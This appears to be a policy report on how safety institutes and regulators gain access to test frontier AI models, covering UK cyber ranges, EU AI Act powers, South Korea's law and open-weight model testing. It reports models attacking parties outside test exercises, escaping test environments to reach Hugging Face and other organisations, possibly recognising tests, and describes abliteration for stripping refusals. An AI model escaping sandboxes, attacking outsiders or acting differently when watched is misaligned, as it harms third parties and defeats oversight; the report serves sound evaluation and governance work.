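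The request may not explain the missing model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed "so far". After the export order in June, Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful with foreign access. Public accounts suggest that a request was enough in September, whereas in June the government had used a legal order with penalties.

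The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded to Reuters' request for comment. The reversal did not oblige any company to share a model.

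The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 launched nearly six weeks before the reported reversal.

### Testing the missed model

The institute did test Mythos 5.1. The study by Järviniemi and colleagues, published on 23 October, included it among eight models, with the cyber filters off and the full reasoning visible. By then customers had had access to the model for weeks, so the results could not affect the decision to release it.

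For this part of the study, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% (one run in 300). Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the newer models were better at recognising the test, even though they could read all of the models' reasoning.

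The 300 runs in which Opus 5.5 made no attacks also covered only 100 challenges, with three attempts at each. If the model behaves the same way each time it attempts a challenge, its true attack rate on such challenges could be as high as about 3%.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and perhaps it would have behaved better on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

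These tests examine how Mythos 5.1 tends to behave, not how well it can hack. As of 1 December, the institute had not yet reported any Anthropic model's performance on its hardest cyber range.

### Zero Energy

That range, Zero Energy, shows what pre-release access can produce when it works. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The institute needed harder tests, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

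*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers belong to three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research, so an intruder who takes over one group does not automatically control the others. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

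An agent starts on an attacker's computer that is connected to the network, but it has no passwords for the network. The institute tells the agent to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research group, and gives no hints about how to do so.

Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path that the designers left for the agent to find. That makes it more like a real network but makes a failure harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which might mean that the model lacked the skill or that the network had no way in.

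Of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote.

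Besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own software. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. After the results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

Four days of access were enough here partly because the model was fast. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than four days in sequence, so the institute must have run some at the same time. If the model had needed a week to break in, no run would have finished in four days, and the institute might have reported seeing no success.

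#### Which claims the result supports

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models can take over a network with stronger controls, without human help, by a route that nobody planted. The repeated successes are also evidence of reliability. If the 12 runs were independent, the institute can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is above about 78%.

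The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also informative because the newer models showed that the task was possible. But even 12 failures in 12 attempts would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

It is much less clear how far the result applies to real companies. The network had automated protection but no security team or AI system to respond to an alarm, and a 15-hour run would give a competent team some time to notice. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore does not show that they could have got through every layer of defence the designers intended.

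Most real networks also use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacks, and have real employees and old, forgotten systems that an attacker can exploit. Some of these differences would make a real attack easier. The institute thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The result lends outside support to OpenAI's judgement that both models reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its internal scale. Because the safeguards were off, it does not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Confirmation that a model is dangerous is more useful to a government than the company's word alone, but it does not show whether the company's precautions are good enough.

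An earlier evaluation shows how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* prudently describes this as a limit on the capabilities Irregular had observed. Irregular's targets differed from the British range, so both results can be correct. But a government that had read Irregular's result as proof that well-defended networks were safe from GPT-6 Astra would have had to change its mind by December.

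### A legal right of access, or a different role

The institute regained access in time for the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its access still depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer count on this access, and that only legislation could change that.

A legal right of access would have helped somewhat in September. As far as public accounts show, the White House made a request, and a company with a legal duty to the British institute would have had a good reason to refuse it or ask for an exemption. A law could also set a minimum testing time and require companies to provide a version of the model without safeguards, so that staff would not have to negotiate these terms each time.

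A British law would bind companies mainly through their business in Britain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at first, so a duty tied to sales in Britain might not have covered it. A company could also delay a British launch to avoid the test, and no British statute could override an American export order like the one in June. A law could also harm the cooperation the institute already receives. After the July incident, Anthropic's researchers shared findings and worked through transcripts with the institute's staff, and that kind of help is hard to write into law. The European Union has nevertheless made access a legal matter.

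Cavanaugh and Camilleri prefer to make the institute less dependent on early access. It already publishes Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry's standard tool. The institute could help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. They also suggest research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think Britain's position outside the two AI superpowers would help the institute act as an honest broker.

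They concede that supporting a domestic testing industry would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision, and they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. The programme would survive another interruption better than pre-release testing would, and much of it would be useful to other countries.

But it would not replace what the institute learns from testing unreleased models. Better software and certified testing firms would not have revealed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy. With an ordinary customer's account, the institute would have had to wait for the launch, and the model's filters might have stopped the attack before anyone learned whether it could succeed. If companies shut the institute out again, it could offer its ranges to American testers who still had access, but it would then depend on their results.

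## The European Union: access demanded by law

Britain's institute needs a company's permission to test a model before release, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse. These powers come from the 2024 AI Act, which the Commission enforces against developers of such models through its AI Office. As of 6 December, the Commission was not publicly known to have demanded access to any model.

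### How an evaluation would work

The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces that part of the Act as of July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information it has formally requested is insufficient. It may also test one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. Before either kind of test, the Office must consult a board of member state representatives.

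The Office can use the second ground without first exhausting document requests. This ground is meant especially for cases where the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, has issued a formal alert about a model. A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. In July the Commission added details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may now ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while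 using it. It may ask for everything the company's own employees can access, and can ask for more. On paper, this goes further than AL3, the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, and further than any access the British institute is known to have had.

Other provisions would solve some of the problems an ordinary API customer faces. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, so rate limits need not stop it from running enough tests. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation, so that the developer cannot see the test questions and train on them. The regulation sets no maximum length for an evaluation, whereas the British institute had four business days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

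The Commission may demand only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its request must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards, and the company can ask for more time. A developer could use each of these steps to delay the evaluation.

The Commission also needs people who can do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Both figures are well below the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought the EU might need for grey- and white-box testing.

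The Commission can appoint outside experts to make up some of the difference. They may come from the Scientific Panel or from an open call, and must protect any confidential material they receive. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the developers, so the Commission may have to choose between recent experience and independence from the industry.

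A company that refuses access, or breaks its other duties under the Act, can be fined up to 3% of its annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

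### What the Code of Practice asks for

Companies will probably arrange most outside testing in Europe themselves, without any use of Article 92. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they should do so. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. After release, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including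 its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Evaluators should also get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what this means in practice. It allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to AL1 (black-box), AL2 (grey-box) and AL3 (white-box) respectively, based on published evaluations, earlier research and conversations with experts.

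This mapping is a proposal, and a company could read the code differently. Suppose a developer is about to release a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 would suit a jump of that size. The developer could offer AL1 and argue that this is enough because it meets best practice, which is one of the three permitted meanings of "appropriate". The Commission would then have to argue that AL1 was inappropriate for this model.

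The standards could also rise without any change to the text. If two or three large developers began to let outsiders fine-tune their models before release, another would find it harder to call black-box access best practice. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time.

The code does little to help any particular national institute, because the company chooses its evaluators. The Korean or Canadian institute could offer its services to OpenAI, but OpenAI could satisfy the code by hiring a private firm instead.

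### The inquiries of autumn 2026

In late August, the Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered security, access for independent testers, monitoring after release and summaries of training data.

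Two incidents from the summer made the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic more pressing. In July, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

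On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It is therefore very unlikely that the Commission had secretly compelled an evaluation of either company's models.

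The July regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers to demand access before it opens formal proceedings, which are a step towards a fine. If the AI Office decides that the two companies' replies are insufficient, it will have met the main condition in Article 92 for testing whether they are complying. It could then ask for the models themselves.

Until then, the Office has only a form of outside-the-box access. It can read what the companies wrote about their test environments, but it hasn't tried to break out of one. The companies also determine how complete those documents are. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident. In that incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted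 with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The companies' best legal defence is Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes. Under it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly covers testing and that the law's drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing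 but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission has also told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This sounds broader than the official's position. The two would be compatible if a company that sells a model in Europe must be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development, while a model it never sells stays outside the Act unless it gets out. Neither the Commission nor a court has said so clearly.

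Whether the Act applies may depend on which model did the damage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach gives the broadest confirmed role to a research model used only inside the company. She argues that such a model may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before a model is first deployed, even if that deployment is internal. On that reading, the exemption might end when staff start using the model for their daily work. But Apollo Research concedes that the position of general-purpose models is uncertain, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to support this view and objections to it.

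OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach and may be an easier case for the Commission. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on 26 June. If Sol was on the European market when it escaped, Article 2(8) would no longer exempt tests of it. However, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached that market.

Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The AI Act regulates products, and its drafters designed it around the moment a company puts one on the market.

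The virus comparison may let the Commission punish a company after an escape, but a safety institute needs to examine a model before anything goes wrong. If the official's reading is right, the Commission has a right to much deeper access than the British institute gets, but often can't use it until later. It might have to wait until a model is on sale in Europe, although it could then check whether the developer had arranged proper testing beforehand.

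### South Korea's law

South Korea's framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's, it treats AI as a product and regulates its safety, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). It also applies to foreign companies, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. But it gives officials much weaker powers than the EU's law does.

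| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based | AI businesses whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users, wherever they are based |
| Training computation that brings the strictest safety duties | 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria |
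| What officials can do | Demand documents and access to the model, including its weights and source code | Demand documents and enter business premises if they suspect a violation |
| Highest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Developers whose models exceed the Korean threshold must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry depends on foreign developers to admit that the threshold applies to them. The European Commission has a similar problem, but it can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of registered users or the size of the training dataset.

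The power to enter premises would be useful against a Korean developer such as Kakao. Inspectors could also visit Anthropic's Seoul office, but the model would presumably be on servers elsewhere. The Korean law has no equivalent of Article 92, so it does not clearly entitle the institute to query a model before release or see its activations. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even afterwards, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay the maximum fine more easily than it could prepare a model for inspection. These limits help explain why the law had not given the institute early access by November.

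### How far a large market can reach

The EU has power over foreign developers because they want to sell to Europeans. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a company can avoid the rules for general-purpose models by not offering its model in the EU and clearly prohibiting others from distributing or using it there. Leaving Europe for good would be expensive, but launching there three months late would cost much less, and European users might blame the Commission for the delay.

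The AI Act, like a British access law, might not apply to a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations. A law that depends on where a model is sold is therefore weakest for some of the models that a safety institute most wants to test.

The US government could also block access, and would find this easier if the Commission asked for more. An order against giving the Commission weights or source code would have a firmer legal basis than the June order, because handing these over is more clearly an export than answering prompts. Under such an order, the developer would have to break European or American law or stop selling the model in Europe. A fine would punish the company without giving the Commission any access.

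In June, before the powers took effect, the EU could only appeal to Washington's interests. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but the export order cut off that access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). She had a point, because American developers earn money in Europe and Washington would hurt them by making it impossible to comply with European law. But nobody has tested whether this argument would persuade an American administration worried about national security.

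A smaller state has far less to bargain with. If Kenya demanded the weights of a frontier model and threatened a fine of 3% of global turnover, the developer would probably stop serving Kenya.

Other parts of the European system would be easier to copy. A state could require companies that sell a model there to give its institute AL1 access, which would demand much less of a developer than full inspection. It could also let the institute run its tests without logging, and keep a list of foreign experts to call on. The European Commission says its own panel includes Canadians, Americans and an Australian. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. A whistleblower could tell a small government about a concealed incident even if that government had no access to the model.

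A smaller state could also require companies to give it copies of any safety documents they have already given the Commission. The Commission may not be free to share these documents itself, because it has to protect companies' trade secrets. Providing copies would take a company little extra work, so the requirement would give it little reason to leave the market. However, the state would still receive the documents only after the EU did, and would learn only what the Commission had thought to ask about. If several countries adopted the same terms together, avoiding them all would be more expensive for a company.

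## Open-weight models: testing what an institute can run itself

An institute needs neither a law nor a developer's permission to examine an open-weight model. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its new model, GLM-5.2. Any institute with enough storage could download them and keep them for good. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but the best closed models were clearly better.

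### What published weights allow

A downloaded model does not change, so an institute with the weights can repeat a test years later. With an API, the developer may replace the model within weeks, before a customer can recheck an odd result. Two institutes can also compare checksums (short codes calculated from a file) to confirm that they tested the same model. Repeated runs may still differ a little because the software and chips that run a model can affect its output.

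The weights also let an institute study and modify the model's internals. It can record activations while the model answers, and train a probe on them to look for signs of test awareness that don't appear in the written output. It can fine-tune the model to see whether a missing ability appears after a little training. It can remove the model's refusal training. In one common method, abliteration, the tester runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and takes the difference between the average activations for each, which gives a direction associated with refusing. The tester then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations in that direction, after which the model mostly stops refusing.

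Attackers can do the same. On 24 October 2026 the American startup Abliteration AI released a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with weakened safeguards, according to InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості. Дослідники виявили проблеми з безпекою нової моделі DeepSeek* (2026). How often an open-weight model refuses in a test is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user can get from it.

Published weights rarely come with outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An institute that downloads such a model usually cannot check whether the training data contained the institute's test questions. One exception is a Swiss public consortium, which published the data and training code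 for its national model along with the weights.

Institutes also don't usually get to test an open-weight model before its release, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights if a test goes badly. Developers sometimes delay publishing the weights for a short time. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in between, but they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted.

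### The hardware

An institute first needs enough memory to hold the model. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB. A typical server has eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. If each has 141 GB of memory, the server has 1,128 GB in total, which leaves about 128 GB for everything else.

Much of that space goes to the text the model is working on. The amount per token depends on the model's design, but if each token took 100 kilobytes, 128 GB would hold about 1.3 million tokens. That is enough for one agent with a very long transcript or about a dozen with 100,000 tokens each, though the software also needs some of the space. An institute that wants to run many long agent tests at once will need a second server.

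Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may use different parameters. Reported sizes are 753 billion parameters for Z.ai's models (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades*, 2026), 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 (Forkast, 2026), and 1.1 trillion for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

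| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Room on one 1,128 GB server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 375 GB left over |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 28 GB left over |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | Does not fit; needs three servers |

Newer accelerators hold more, and quantised weights take up less space.

Fine-tuning can take far more memory than running a model. A common method of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a one-trillion-parameter model, which would fill at least 114 of these accelerators. Methods that need less memory train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. The right to fine-tune a very large model is therefore of limited use to an institute with one server.

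Renting accelerators lets an institute avoid buying hardware that will soon be too small. If each one costs $3 an hour, running eight continuously for four weeks costs about $16,000. Most institutes could probably afford that for an important model, though they would also need engineers who can set up the software.

For a single test, using the developer's API is usually cheaper than hosting the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at Z.ai's own prices. But an API customer cannot see the model's activations, reveals the test questions to the API provider and may get a degraded version of the model. Hosting makes more sense for an institute that plans many tests, wants to keep its questions private or needs access to the model's internals.

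Institutes can also share computers. Singapore's institute ran the February 2025 joint tests in all ten languages on behalf of the Network, and one member could similarly host a large open-weight model for the others. The Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, which could presumably also run evaluations. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that Japan, Britain, Canada and EU governments are investing in computing infrastructure to depend less on foreign suppliers. If an institute loses a rented server, it can move its copy of the weights to another one, which nobody could do with Fable 5 in June.

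An institute with very little money can start with smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance that frontier models had reached a year or less before.

### What government tests have found

The British institute's study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models in mid-2026. It used 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst might solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

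On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both did relatively worse on the long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. Safeguards barely interfered, although V4-Pro refused a few tasks before complying when asked again a few times.

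CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in more detail how to run such a test. The American centre, which NIST now calls CAISSI, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without any outside API. It stored the model at one byte per parameter because Z.ai seemed to do so for its own customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

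GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best American models on school mathematics competitions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

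A smaller institute could reproduce only half of this comparison. CAISI tested the American models' abilities without their outer safeguards. A Kenyan team, for example, could run GLM-5.2 just as CAISI did, but it would have to test GPT-5.5 with those safeguards on.

Private tests matter even when the weights are public. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and they included two that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. CAISI openly promotes American interests, so foreign readers might distrust its low scores for Chinese models, but they can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. The British institute's separate finding on short hacking tasks also supports CAISI's judgement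 that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

The same weights can produce different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint British and American report later that month. The set-up or scoring presumably changed.

The joint report was about Kimi K3, which scored 32% on the same test. The model did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help.

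#### Results by language

Test results in one language may not predict results in another. In November 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, political questions in four languages. The answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. An institute that tested only in English would have found little censorship.

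Anyone who downloads Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could rerun the network's February 2025 prompts and probably find out which model produced which anonymous results. An institute could also compare either model's activations for the same request in Korean and English to see whether the internal signal associated with refusal is weaker in Korean.

#### What the institutes left untried

These evaluations mostly treated open-weight models as black boxes. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusal training. The British institute did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Neither reports fine-tuning the models. The scores are therefore closer to what a casual user would get than to what a skilled attacker could get.

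In an October 2026 study, the British institute, AISI, made more use of the weights. It tested whether filtering dangerous data out of the training set was a good safeguard for open-weight protein models. Filtering was effective and blocked little else, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An evaluator who could only send prompts would not have found that weakness.

Other institutes have published less. South Korea's list of 42 tested models, which came without scores, included open-weight ones, according to 이.

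### How far open-weight models trail

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a general index of ability, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest score was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will grow daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's measure leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released.

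Other estimates of the gap vary with the tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different general index and averaged the gap over the first months of 2026. Mozilla got a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap looks larger for hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British institute's range in the summer was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

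CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical model first developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93% chance. To express the gap in months, CAISI works out when the American frontier was at V4 Pro's level.

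The formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is only roughly true. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, but scored 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's tests that spring. An estimate such as "four months behind" can therefore be accurate for one ability but not for another.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones

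An institute that cannot inspect Claude Fable 5.2 might study the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro instead and assume the two are similar. This works best for abilities that Kimi has. If Kimi can carry out an attack, a stronger closed model probably can too, but the institute should still check, because models have different strengths.

An institute can learn almost nothing about a closed model from an open-weight model's failures. An institute that had tested only Kimi K3 on ExploitBench would have recorded no cases of an attacker running their own code. It might then have told its government that AI could not yet do this, when the best closed models were already doing it in about half the tasks.

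Tests of open-weight models also do not show how well a closed model's safeguards work. A closed model's developer can place filters around it, monitor its users and ban accounts, but nobody can impose these measures on every copy of a model whose weights are public. Kimi K3 will attempt a cyberattack, but this does not show whether Fable 5.2's filters would stop one.

A model's tendencies are even harder to infer from another model. In the British institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which spread malicious code through software that others rely on. If behaviour can change that much between one company's models, a differently trained model from another company is a poor guide.

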